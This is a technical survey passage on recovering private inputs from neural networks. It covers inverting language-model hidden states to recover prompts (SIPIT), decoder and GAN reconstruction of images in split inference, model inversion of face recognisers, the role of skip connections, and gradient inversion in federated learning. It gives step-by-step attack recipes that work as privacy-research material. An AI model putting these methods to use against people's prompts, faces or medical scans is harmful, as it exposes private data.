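For text an attacker does not need to invert the blocks. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts of any given length, and it is enough that no two of them share the same hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves this for the state at the last token, which sees the whole prompt. The proof treats the weights as the variable:

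1. Fix two different prompts and measure the distance between their final states for every possible setting of the weights. If the network's functions are smooth enough, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has probability zero of landing on it.
2. The distance is not zero for all weights, because one can construct weights that separate the prompts. For example, an attention head can make the last position look almost entirely at the first token where the two prompts differ.
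3. Random initial weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability 1. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, they separate all pairs with probability 1.
4. Gradient descent could create a collision only by squashing a whole region of weights onto the thin set, and a finite number of steps does so with probability zero.

For example, if a model had a single weight θ and two prompts had the final states θ and θ², those states would be equal only at θ = 0 and θ = 1. A random θ from a continuous range is almost surely neither.

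The smoothness condition, called real-analyticity, covers common activation functions such as GELU and tanh but not ReLU. Someone can also build a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens identical vectors, but experiments found none in ordinary models. The researchers compared the final states of 100,000 prompts in six models, about five billion pairs per layer. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, compared with a collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collision among 343 billion pairs per model.

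### Recovering a prompt token by token

Injectivity alone would leave an attacker to try every possible prompt. With the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, an early language model, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. The recovery algorithm SIPIT avoids this by using the order in which a language model processes text. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the attacker can find the tokens one at a time:

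1. Run the model on each candidate for the first token until the result matches the first stolen state.
2. Keep that token, and run the model on each candidate for the second token, until the result matches the second stolen state.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

For 20 tokens this takes at most about a million trials (20 × 50,257). In practice it takes far fewer, because SIPIT uses the gradient of the mismatch to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, including some made of random tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2's states in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. In a larger model with a vocabulary of 32,000, SIPIT examined about 60 candidates per token.

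SIPIT only runs the model forwards. Although the network is residual, SIPIT does not use its resemblance to a differential equation or the Lipschitz constants of its blocks.

The method needs white-box access and the states at every position of one layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* leaves efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. The method also does not extend to images. A vision transformer treats each patch of a picture as a token, and a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels has about 10¹⁸⁴⁹ possible values, too many for an attacker to try. In a typical vision transformer every patch also influences every other, so the method cannot recover them one at a time. PEEL recovered images from vision transformers by approximate optimisation, but without any guarantee, and the quality varied with the number of blocks.

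### What rounding and noise do to the guarantee

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but a stored state has limited precision, so the guarantee for the last state must fail for long prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B that state consists of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision, and a token from the vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states, and the model accepts much longer prompts. Meaningful prompts are far rarer than random sequences, so their last states may still all differ. SIPIT avoids the limit because it uses each state to recover only one more token.

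SIPIT still recovers the prompt if the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves that half the smallest distance is also the exact limit for keeping a set of prompts distinct, since any larger error could merge the closest two.

Rounding the states can exceed that limit. Von Strauss rounded the final-token states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts drawn from a pool of 100,000 texts. No two prompts collided with 8 bits per number, but 1,713 pairs did with 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. A single extreme value set the spacing for a whole layer, so a better rounding scheme might cause fewer collisions. The colliding pairs are a tiny share of the billions possible, so storing features in 4 bits is not much of a defence.

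Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network, which still computes its states at higher precision. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* reports no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, and SIPIT recovered every token of 50 short prompts from two of them.

Deliberate noise can also exceed the limit, but it makes the state less useful to the model. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, added Gaussian noise to a stored state and had an attacker pick the right prompt from a list of candidates. None of the 1,536 noise settings kept the state both moderately useful to the model and moderately private against an attacker who knew the noise distribution. One design made a naive attacker 13 times less successful, but the informed attacker still found the right prompt every time. A trained decoder recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from clean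 states, but none under the most protective kind of noise.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about the word "invertible". *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible in the strict sense, because their components can map different vectors to the same output. A search over arbitrary vectors can find an input that matches a model's output but looks nothing like the original. The input is unique only if the search is restricted to actual text. In the terms used above for residual blocks, a language model is injective on prompts, but the proof does not show that its blocks are invertible.

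### Later attacks on hidden states

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a variant that searches over continuous vectors and chooses a token only at the end of each search. On 10-token prompts from web pages, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer, and 97.5% with twice as many search steps and five times as many candidate tokens. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the variant recovered 96 at 30.6 seconds per token.

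Of the 542 tokens the variant recovered wrongly, 417 began with a space, and the most frequent failures were very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their vectors lie so close together that a small error can confuse them. Names, technical terms and digits have more distinctive vectors, and the variant recovered them almost perfectly. An exact-match rate can therefore understate the harm, because a reader could fill in the words that were recovered wrongly.

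An attacker can also tell, without seeing the original, whether the recovery worked. Słowikowski and Majewski ran each recovered prompt through the model again and added up the differences between the resulting states and the stolen ones. By the end of the prompt, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude. This check is rarely as clear for images, because a wrong image can match deep features well.

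An attacker who has a single hidden state can try to recover the meaning of the prompt instead of its exact words. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes such an attack on language models running on users' own devices. The attack predicts one hidden state of 2,048 numbers from physical signals that the device gives off, so the device doesn't need to send or store its features. A decoder trained on public prompts and their hidden states then turns the prediction into text with a similar meaning to the prompt.

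## Recovering inputs when the weights are unknown

PEEL and SIPIT both need the weights of the network they attack. An attacker who lacks them can train a decoder network to turn features back into images. The decoder learns from examples, so the attacker does not have to invert any block or know how many there are.

### Training a decoder from examples

The attack has three steps:

1. Run many images through the device's part of the network and keep each image together with its features.
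2. Train the decoder to output the image when given the features, adjusting its weights to shrink the difference between its output and the real image.
3. Give the trained decoder the features of a stranger's image.

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of a close copy of AlexNet to reconstruct images from that layer's features. Once trained, a decoder took about 5 milliseconds per reconstruction, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, which uses gradients to search for an image with matching features. The decoders also worked on features that have no gradient, which the search cannot handle.

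*Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) applies the decoder to split inference. The attacker runs the server and can query the device's layers with chosen images, perhaps by buying one of the devices. If queries are impossible, the attacker trains a substitute for the device's layers on data that resemble the original training data, then uses the substitute to search for the input image.

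A decoder needs features that depend on the image and training images that resemble the one being recovered, but it doesn't need an inverse formula or a victim network whose residual branches are contractions. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) tested how close the resemblance must be. The victim was a plain convolutional network that recognised 530 people, and the attacker saw its 530 output scores instead of intermediate features. A decoder trained on 9,881 other celebrities, none of them among the 530, reconstructed the faces accurately. One trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 did much worse.

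### Detail from the features and detail from the decoder

The earlier example block, x − 3 · max(0, x), turns both −2 and 1 into −2. Suppose that nine in ten of the training inputs that give this output are 1 and the rest are −2. A decoder trained to minimise squared error returns their average, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, which is neither input. A decoder that draws samples returns 1 nine times out of ten and −2 otherwise. The attacker can know only from the features that the input was 1 or −2, because the decoder's preference for 1 comes entirely from the training set.

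Averaging the images that match the features produces blur wherever those images differ, so blurry regions show roughly where the features don't determine the image. A sampling decoder fills these regions with sharp, plausible detail, and a viewer can't tell from the image which details are guessed.

Even a decoder that averages can supply information the features lack. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed hand-designed features from greyscale versions of photographs and trained decoders to reconstruct the photographs in colour. The decoders usually coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, left some people grey, and occasionally chose the wrong colour. They also reproduced a picture's overall brightness well from features designed not to depend on it. To test whether the features retained some trace of brightness, Dosovitskiy and Brox multiplied the input's pixel values by 10 or by 0.1. The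 reconstruction hardly changed, so the decoder was inferring brightness from the rest of the picture.

Invented detail matters more when the image is a face. Yang and colleagues gave their attacker only some of the 530 scores, starting with the highest. For one photograph of a face in profile, the decoder returned a frontal face from the top 10 or 50 scores and a profile from the top 100. The frontal pose came from the training images, which were mostly frontal, and the profile came from the victim's scores. Someone who saw only a frontal reconstruction could not have known that the pose was wrong.

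An attacker with a sampling decoder can draw several reconstructions from the same features and compare them. Details that differ between them are ones the decoder could not determine from the features. Details that stay the same may still come from the training set, like green grass. Changing one detail of a known image and checking whether the reconstruction changes to match, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did with brightness, is a better test of what the features carry than comparing the reconstruction's features with the stolen ones, since a wrong image can match too.

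### Attacks on split inference in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks rely on image generators, which already encode a great deal about what pictures look like. In *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that checks for fakes. They trained it on about 122,000 celebrity photographs, none showing a person from the victim network's training set.

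The attack searches for a generator input whose image has features close to the target features, then adjusts the values passed between the generator's blocks. It starts with the early blocks, which control the overall face, and ends with the late ones, which control fine detail. A limit on the size of each adjustment keeps the result looking like a face. The attack does not train a decoder on pairs of images and features.

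The main version of the attack needs the victim's weights. The black-box version replaces the gradient with a search that queries the device with each variation it tries. The victim was an 18-layer residual network, split at three depths, that processed 64 by 64 face images. The table gives the mean PSNR in decibels, with LPIPS, a perceptual score, in brackets. LPIPS compares the features that a standard image network computes from the original and the reconstruction, and lower is better.

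| Attack | Access to the victim | Shallow split | Middle split | Deep split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN search | Weights | 33.1 (0.048) | 27.4 (0.118) | 21.8 (0.223) |
| Learned decoder | Queries | 25.1 (0.241) | 23.0 (0.279) | 20.8 (0.292) |
| GAN search | Queries | 19.3 (0.261) | 17.5 (0.287) | 14.3 (0.357) |

Qiu and colleagues compare the black-box version of their attack only with an earlier GAN attack, which it beats. The simple learned decoder of He, Zhang and Lee beats both, outperforming Qiu and colleagues' version by 5 to 6 decibels, and needs no further queries once the attacker has trained it. An attacker who knows the weights can do 8 decibels better than the decoder at the shallow split, but only 1 decibel better at the deep one.

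The GAN search also depends on training the generator on images similar to those being recovered. When Qiu and colleagues trained the generator on a different collection of faces, the white-box PSNR at the deep split fell from 21.8 to 18.9.

In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of image-feature pairs an attacker needs. Their decoder has two stages. The first maps the features to an estimate, z, in the compressed format of a pretrained autoencoder, a network that shrinks pictures to small grids of numbers and expands them again. Expanding z gives a blurry picture. The second stage adapts Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, by flow matching, which trains a network v to predict the direction from z to the compressed version of the real image. The decoder then takes one Euler step, z + v(z), which has the same form as a residual block's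 update, and expands the result.

Ren and colleagues trained the decoder on 4,096 ImageNet pictures and their features, less than 0.32% of the ImageNet training set, and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows the results for a 50-layer residual network, split after the third block of each group. The feature counts are for the usual 224 by 224 input, which has 150,528 pixel values. The last column gives the share of pictures for which a vision-language model, which describes images in words, identified the same main object in the original and the reconstruction.

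| Split in | Features sent | PSNR | Classified correctly | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 802,816 | 30.0 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Second group | 401,408 | 29.7 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Third group | 200,704 | 26.3 | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| Fourth group | 100,352 | 20.3 | 36.8% | 18.0% |

A 50-layer residual network classifies about 75% of the original photographs correctly, so the first three reconstructions lose little that matters for classification. However, the reconstructions were also scored with a 50-layer residual network, which may be more accurate on pictures rebuilt from features like its own.

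At the deepest split, cutting the training set from 4,096 pairs to 128 lowered the PSNR from 20.3 to 19.0 and the share classified correctly from 36.8% to 27.7%. The share was higher with 256 pairs (31.1%) than with 1,024 (27.7%), so differences of a few points mean little. A small number of pairs is enough because the generator had already learned from a very large number of images, and the decoder only has to learn how the victim's features correspond to images.

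Leggio and colleagues studied vision transformers on devices that alter the tokens before sending them. A 224 by 224 picture becomes 196 tokens, one per patch. The device may drop or merge some to save bandwidth, or shuffle them to try to hide the layout. Shuffling defeats an ordinary decoder, lowering the average structural similarity (SSIM) of its reconstructions from 0.700 to 0.246. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and is 1 when they are identical.

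Their attack adds two networks in front of the decoder. The first predicts each token's original position, and the second estimates the missing tokens. For each split point, they trained all three networks on a random quarter of the ImageNet training set, about 320,000 images. With the attack, reconstructions from shuffled tokens were about as good as those from unshuffled tokens at splits from shallow to deep, because each token still carries information about its position.

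Dropping tokens gave more protection, but the amount depended on how the victim model was trained. Leggio and colleagues compared two transformers with the same architecture, one trained to classify and the other, a masked autoencoder, first trained to fill in hidden patches. In one setting, dropping 40 tokens after each of four blocks left 36 of the 196 patches. The attack still reached an SSIM above 0.5 on the masked autoencoder in that setting, as it did at every other split point tested. Reconstructions from the classifier became substantially worse at the later splits.

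The surviving tokens had already exchanged information with the dropped ones, so some of the missing picture was recoverable. The attacker's second network filled in the rest with estimates, and SSIM does not distinguish recovered content from estimated content. Ordinary queries are also not enough for this attack. The position network learns from tokens whose true positions the attacker knows, and the decoder learns from unshuffled features, so the attacker must be able to run the device's layers with these alterations switched off, which is easy if the model is public.

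Perera and colleagues predict a distribution of possible images for the given features. Their first network estimates the average compressed image that fits the features, how far each value is likely to vary, and how neighbouring values vary together. The attack draws a starting point from this distribution, and a version of Stable Diffusion turns it into a picture. This generator receives the features at every step, whereas the generator of Ren and colleagues receives them only through the starting point. Each new draw gives another picture for the same features.

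The training set had 68,410 pairs from ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, and the test set had 4,474 other pictures. The attacked models were ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and four vision transformers. Only one set of grid-shaped features was used from each model, so the results do not show the effect of depth. The mean PSNR was between 20.2 and 21.8, and LPIPS was between 0.154 and 0.197. In the vision-language test, the main object was the same in 72% to 75% of pictures.

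Perera and colleagues also retrained the earlier attacks under the same conditions. On ConvNeXt, the first stage of the method of Ren and colleagues had a PSNR of 21.8 and an LPIPS of 0.431. The distribution method had a lower PSNR, 20.8, but a far better LPIPS, 0.171. When they started from the average alone, without random spread, the PSNR rose to 21.2 and the LPIPS worsened to 0.262. Sampling therefore lowers pixel accuracy somewhat, as one would expect, because PSNR favours blurry images.

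### How three scores can disagree about one face

A reconstruction of a 64 by 64 greyscale photograph of a face could match the original except for being 50 intensity levels darker throughout. Its MSE would be 2,500 and its PSNR 14.2 decibels. Another could be perfect except for 128 pixels around the eyes, each wrong by 60 levels. Its MSE would be 112.5 and its PSNR 27.6 decibels. The second scores much better, but a person who knew the sitter might recognise the first more easily.

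A perceptual score such as LPIPS penalises blur and rewards realistic texture, so a sharp face with invented skin, hair and eyelashes can score well even if it matches no real person, or the wrong one. An identity test checks whether the original and the reconstruction show the same person, and a reconstruction can fail it despite doing well on both other scores. The result also depends on the face recogniser used, since two recognisers disagreed widely about PEEL's reconstructions.

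Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) also used people as judges in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*. They showed five annotators each original face with a reconstruction and asked whether the two showed the same person, mixing in mismatched pairs to check for bias. For pictures of objects, the annotators named what they saw, and the researchers ranked 14 classifiers by how often people recognised the reconstructions. SSIM agreed with the human ranking on only about 65% of pairs of classifiers and LPIPS on about 70%, where chance would give 50%.

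Sun and colleagues' agreement figures are for images of objects rebuilt from training gradients, so they may not carry over exactly to faces rebuilt from features. They are still a reason to distrust a claim of privacy, or of leakage, that rests on a single score. Of the four recent attacks on split inference, only Qiu and colleagues reconstructed a dataset of faces, and they reported pixel and perceptual scores but no identity test. Their 33.1 decibels at the shallow split implies a typical pixel error of under 6 levels, so most of those faces are probably recognisable. At the deep split, the generator supplies more of the face, and the scores are not enough to tell whether the person is recognisable.

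### Residual and plain victims

Learned decoders do not need skip connections. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders worked on AlexNet, where PEEL failed, although their error roughly doubled from the last convolutional layer to the first fully connected layer.

Ren and colleagues used the same method to attack AlexNet and a residual network. Reconstructions from AlexNet's last convolutional layer scored 20.6 decibels, and the judge classified 28.8% of them correctly. Those from the residual network's last group scored 20.3 decibels, and the judge classified 36.8% correctly. The similar pixel scores suggest that skip connections make little difference to a decoder, but the comparison is not controlled because the networks also differ in depth, accuracy and the size of the attacked layer's output. At the usual input size, AlexNet's layer outputs 43,264 numbers and the residual network's outputs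 100,352.

The task a victim network was trained on may matter more than its architecture. When Dosovitskiy and Brox allowed AlexNet's own weights to be trained for reconstruction, they recovered images almost perfectly from its last convolutional layer. A network without skip connections can therefore preserve an image through five convolutional layers, and AlexNet lost detail largely because it had learned to classify. Leggio and colleagues found a similar difference between two residual networks built from the same blocks. Reconstruction quality stayed nearly constant with depth for the masked autoencoder, which had learned to reconstruct images, but not for the classifier.

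Comparisons of network families need the same caution. *DIA Diffusion based Inverse Network Attack on Collaborative Inference* (2024) found vision transformers significantly more vulnerable than convolutional networks. In Perera and colleagues' results, however, the convolutional network's LPIPS score falls in the middle of the four transformers' scores.

Depth has a clearer effect. In the 50-layer network, reconstructions remained good as long as there were more features than pixel values, but became much worse in the last group, where there are fewer. Deeper features are also more specialized for classification, so the number of features alone may not explain the drop in quality.

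### Whether exact invertibility still matters

A decoder can reconstruct images from networks that have no inverse, so a non-invertible network does not necessarily protect its inputs. Leakage requires only a strong statistical connection between features and images, which a decoder can learn without small steps or a contraction. Tao and colleagues instead argue that residual networks leak because their differential equations are reversible.

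Invertibility affects how much an attacker can recover. If a network has a stable inverse, its features determine the picture, so an attacker could correct any details the decoder invents by using more training pairs or a better decoder. In the last group of an ordinary classifier, different pictures can share the same features, so a decoder can only produce a likely picture, which may not be the one the user sent.

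Invertibility also matters for precision. With the weights, the inverse of i-RevNet recovers every pixel exactly after rounding. Ren and colleagues' best result, 30 decibels, corresponds to a typical error of about 8 intensity levels. That is accurate enough to see what a photograph shows, but the decoder might get a small detail of a face wrong even though the features contain enough information to determine it.

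An unstable inverse protects inputs less against a trained decoder than against an attacker who uses the inverse formula. Inverting an affine coupling network can produce infinite errors when the attacker divides by a tiny learned factor, but a decoder doesn't do that division. It would probably learn to ignore the directions that rounding has destroyed and rebuild the picture from the rest. This is a prediction, since none of these attacks targeted a coupling network.

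## Whether a recovered input is training data

The formulas, searches and decoders described so far all recover or estimate the input that produced a given set of features. Tao and colleagues need more than this for the fourth step of their argument, that a reversible network exposes its training data. No reversal method checks whether an input came from the training set, and they all work on other inputs too.

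The demonstration by Tao and colleagues cannot show that a recovered input is training data. They say in the text that they downloaded the recovered picture from the Internet, but call it training data in the figure caption. The rule that processed the picture was written by hand, not trained, so it has no training data to expose.

### When reversal returns a training example

If a hospital trains a residual network to classify chest X-rays and publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can try to reconstruct a scan from its features, even one taken years after training ended. To recover a training scan this way, they would need that scan's features. The weights do not contain those features, and computing them requires the scan itself.

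Even when a network is exactly invertible, a recovered input need not be training data. An attacker could invent a set of features and run the network backwards on them, but the result would only be some image that produces those features. Accurate recovery is not a sign of training data either, since i-RevNet, which is reversible by design, reconstructed random noise almost as accurately as photographs.

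The fourth step holds if the attacker has the features of training examples. In split learning, a server receives the features of every training scan. A hospital might also store a feature vector for each training scan so that doctors can look up similar cases. Anyone who inverts these features recovers training data, and knows it is training data because of where the features came from.

Attackers without such features have other routes to the training set:

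| Route | What the attacker holds | What they may obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Input recovery | One scan's features, and access to the network or a substitute for it | That scan, whether or not it was used in training |
| Model inversion | The weights, and public images of the same kind | An image typical of one category |
| Gradient inversion | The weights, and the update from one training step | The scans used in that step |
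| Reconstruction from final weights | The weights after training | Some training examples |
| Extraction from a generator | Access to a model that produces images or text | Copies of examples it has memorised |
| Membership inference | A particular scan, and the network's scores for it | Whether that scan was in the training set |

The terminology can hide these differences. Tao and colleagues describe model inversion as inferring features of a given input from a network's output, which is input recovery. Yang and colleagues distinguish recovering an input from producing a representative example of a class, and show that one decoder can do both. Their decoder reconstructs a real photograph from the scores a face recogniser produced for it. If it is instead given invented scores that put 100% on one person, it returns a representative face for that person.

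### Model inversion

According to *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), the earliest model inversion attack inferred sensitive attributes, such as genetic markers, from a linear model. In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart extended the idea to shallow face-recognition networks. Their attack adjusted the pixels of an image until the network confidently identified it as a chosen person. The attack produced low-resolution grey faces. Yang and colleagues found that it failed on convolutional networks, where an image can score highly without looking like a face.

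Newer attacks search only among realistic images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the usual method, which works as follows for a face recogniser:

1. Take an image generator that has learned from public photographs of other people.
2. Generate a face from a random input w, and have the recogniser score it.
3. Use the recogniser's gradients to change w so that the score for the chosen person rises.
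4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the recogniser is confident.

The attacker minimises −log P(y | G(w)), where G(w) is the generated face and P is the probability the recogniser gives to person y. The attack never uses the features of a real photograph. PEEL's generative baseline was an attack of this type, which is partly why comparing the two methods' pixel errors was so uninformative.

The strongest recent result comes from Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They attacked a 152-layer residual network trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 people. A separate classifier matched faces from a widely used 2022 attack to the right person 82.3% of the time. Smith and colleagues raised this to 96.9% by changing the quantity the attack minimises and making its steps ten times larger. The same changes raised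 the rate on CelebA from 45.9% to 69.5%.

The gradient of −log P fades as the recogniser's confidence approaches 100%. The gradient with respect to the chosen person's raw score is P minus a target value, which is normally 1. Smith and colleagues' new objective sets the target to about 1.05, so the gradient is still about −0.05 at full confidence and the search continues to improve the face.

These percentages depend on the classifier used to recognise the faces. Smith and colleagues also used a second classifier, trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to images, which makes it rely more on visible features. It recognised only 46.3% of a set of faces of which the standard classifier had recognised 82.3%. For a recogniser that had itself been trained this way, the standard classifier recognised 43.0% of the faces and the second recognised 90.1%. *Revisiting Model Inversion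 Evaluation* (2025) reassessed 27 attack set-ups and found that many of the faces counted as successes did not look like the person. The 96.9% therefore measures recognition by a classifier, and a human viewer might recognise fewer of the faces.

For the hospital, a successful attack would produce a typical image of pneumonia. The image would combine what the classifier associates with pneumonia and what the generator learned from other scans, and would not need to resemble any patient's scan. The privacy risk is much greater when each category is a person, as in face recognition.

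### Skip connections and model inversion

Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, tested whether skip connections make model inversion easier. In residual networks with four groups of blocks, they removed the skip connections from one group at a time, so each block in that group computed g(x) instead of x + g(x). They trained each altered network with the same settings as the original. They excluded the third group from the experiment, which holds many of the weights, because removing its skip connections made the classifier much less accurate.

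The table gives the percentage of generated faces that a separate classifier matched to the right person in FaceScrub:

| Layers | All skip connections | None in group 1 | None in group 2 | None in group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 90.8 | 83.3 | 77.9 | 80.6 |
| 50 | 82.8 | 73.2 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| 101 | 83.0 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 58.7 |
| 152 | 86.5 | 80.4 | 69.0 | 68.4 |

Every removal made the attack less successful. Koh and colleagues say that the last group consistently matters most, but in the 34-layer row the second group matters more. Elsewhere the paper gives 71.9 for the 34-layer network without skip connections in its last group, which would fit the claim, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake. For the 152-layer network, the second and fourth groups matter almost equally.

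More accurate classifiers tend to be easier to invert, and removing skip connections lowers accuracy, so lower accuracy may explain some of these drops. Koh and colleagues therefore also compared networks at points in training where their accuracy was similar. Removing the last group's skip connections still lowered the attack's success by roughly 10 to 15 points in residual networks and by 30 to 35 points in DenseNets, which append a block's input to its output instead of adding the two. The effect also appeared with three other attacks and on photographs of dogs. The dogs are classified by breed, so a successful attack produces a convincing beagle, not a particular dog, much as an attack on a pneumonia classifier would produce a typical scan.

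#### Why the last group might matter most

The proposed explanation concerns gradients, which pass backwards through the network from its scores to the image. If L is the quantity the attack minimises, a residual block with input x and output y passes back

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂y · (1 + ∂g/∂x).

The 1 comes from the skip connection. If ∂g/∂x is 0.1 in each of three blocks, together they multiply the gradient by 1.1³, or about 1.33. Without the skip connections, they multiply it by 0.1³, or 0.001. The gradient passes through the last group first on its way back, so damage there affects the gradient in every earlier group.

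However, another of their measurements suggests that a weak gradient is not the whole explanation. When the 101-layer network had no skip connections in its last group, the attack still found faces to which the network gave a probability close to 1 of being the right person. But the separate classifier recognised far fewer of them as that person. Koh and colleagues conclude that the gradients lead the attack to false matches. Networks trained without those skip connections may also recognise people by features that other networks detect less well.

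Later experiments by Smith and colleagues give some support to this second explanation. On a 152-layer network without skip connections in the last group, the standard attack matched the right person 47.4% of the time, and their stronger attack 63.1%. Under the judge that relies more on visible features, the standard attack succeeded about as often on the altered network (47.0%) as on the ordinary one (46.3%). On CelebA, the altered network appeared to leak very little under either judge, but its accuracy had fallen from 84.5% to 53.7%.

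#### Removing the connections after training

RepVGG is a network design that uses skip connections during training and then removes them to run faster. During training, each block adds the outputs of a 3-by-3 convolution, a 1-by-1 convolution and a skip connection. All three are linear once training has fixed the normalisation, so a single convolution can replace them. For example, if the branches compute 2x, 0.5x and x for a single number x, the replacement computes 3.5x.

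Koh and colleagues attacked seven RepVGG networks before and after the merger. The attack's success changed by less than one percentage point for each network, for example from 80.7% to 80.6% in one of the larger versions. They also prove that the two forms have the same gradients because they compute the same function, so an attack that uses gradients works equally well on both.

A network without skip connections can be just as vulnerable as one that has them if both compute the same function. Skip connections matter because of how they shape the function that training produces. Two VGG networks, which never had skip connections, were less vulnerable, at 49.4% and 55.6%, but they also differ from residual networks in other ways.

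#### The redesigned networks and their cost

Koh and colleagues turned their finding into three defences. One removes the skip connections of the last group from the start. Another keeps them but multiplies the signal they carry by 0.2, so that a block outputs g(x) + 0.2x. The last trains the full network for 5 passes through the data, removes the connections and continues for 95 more. For the 101-layer network, the results were:

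| Network | Correctly classified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9% | 83.0% |
| Skip connections of the last group removed | 92.4% | 58.7% |
| Scaled by 0.2 | 93.8% | 71.1% |
| Removed after 5 passes | 94.2% | 77.3% |
| BiDO, an earlier defence | 90.3% | 67.1% |
| BiDO with the connections removed | 89.1% | 41.4% |

Complete removal lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, which means nearly 50% more mistakes. A hospital could hardly accept that to protect against an attack that would produce a typical scan. The gentler defences lower accuracy less but also protect less. Another defence, BiDO, makes a network's features depend less on its inputs. On the 50- and 152-layer networks, it left the attack less successful than removal did but lowered accuracy more. In a 169-layer DenseNet, removal cut the attack's success from 77.2% to 6.8%, but accuracy also fell from 94.3% to 72.1%.

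MaxViT, a vision transformer, had a better trade-off. Removing the skip connections from its first group lowered accuracy by 1.9 points and cut the attack's success from 80.8% to 25.2%. Koh and colleagues also showed people a real photograph of each of the 530 individuals beside one face generated from each version of the network. In about 70% of the choices, people picked the face from the original network as the better likeness. That confirms that the original network leaks more, but a 70–30 split is weak evidence for a threefold difference in leakage.

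#### How this differs from reversing blocks

Block reversal and Koh and colleagues' model inversion attack use skip connections differently. In reversal, the attacker has a block's output y, and the skip connection makes y a good first guess at the input x. The attacker then has to remove the correction g(x), which is why the Lipschitz constant of g matters. In model inversion, the attacker has no y from a real image. The skip connection only helps carry gradients back to the generator, and the attack can work on blocks that have no inverse.

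A defence against recovering training data from a model therefore does not prevent reconstruction of an input from its features, or vice versa. Removing the last group's skip connections does not protect a user whose phone sends features from the second group to a server. Likewise, an attacker who could exactly reverse the hospital's entire classifier would still need a training scan's features to recover that scan by reversal.

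### Reconstructing scans from shared gradients

In federated learning, several hospitals can train a classifier together without pooling their scans. Each hospital computes how the shared weights should change to fit its own scans and sends only that update to a server. In the simplest version, the update is the gradient from one batch of scans. The server also has the weights, and can use them with the update to try to reconstruct the scans.

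The general attack starts with a guessed image, computes the gradient it would produce, and changes the image until this gradient matches the real one. Some networks allow an exact calculation instead. Suppose the first layer connects every neuron to every pixel, and each neuron computes w · x + b and then applies a ReLU. By the chain rule, one image x contributes c · x to the gradient of the weights w and c to the gradient of the bias b, for some number c. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x. For an image with pixel values 0.2 and 0.5 and c = 3, the gradients are (0.6, 1.5) and 3, and the division gives (0.2, 0.5).

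With several images in a batch, the division returns a mixture unless only one image activated the neuron. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, found a way to continue from the isolated images to the rest:

1. Find a neuron that only scan A activated, and divide to recover A.
2. Try every possible label for A and keep the one that reproduces the observed gradient. A mixture of scans fits no label, so this step also detects false recoveries.
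3. Compute A's contribution to every other neuron's gradient and subtract it.
4. A neuron that A and B both activated now holds only B's contribution, so divide again to recover B.

The attack recovered 94% to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, from a single update and without tampering with the network. When the server could change the network's biases beforehand, it recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred images on many datasets. The images recovered first tend to be unusual, such as very dark photographs, because few other images activate the same neurons. In a hospital, the first scans to leak might therefore be the most distinctive.

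These experiments used a network with random weights and only two layers, the first with 1,000 neurons. The calculation does not carry over directly to a residual network, which starts with a convolution whose gradients sum contributions from many places in the image. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) extends exact methods to small convolutional networks and reports recovering 24 images from a batch of 32.

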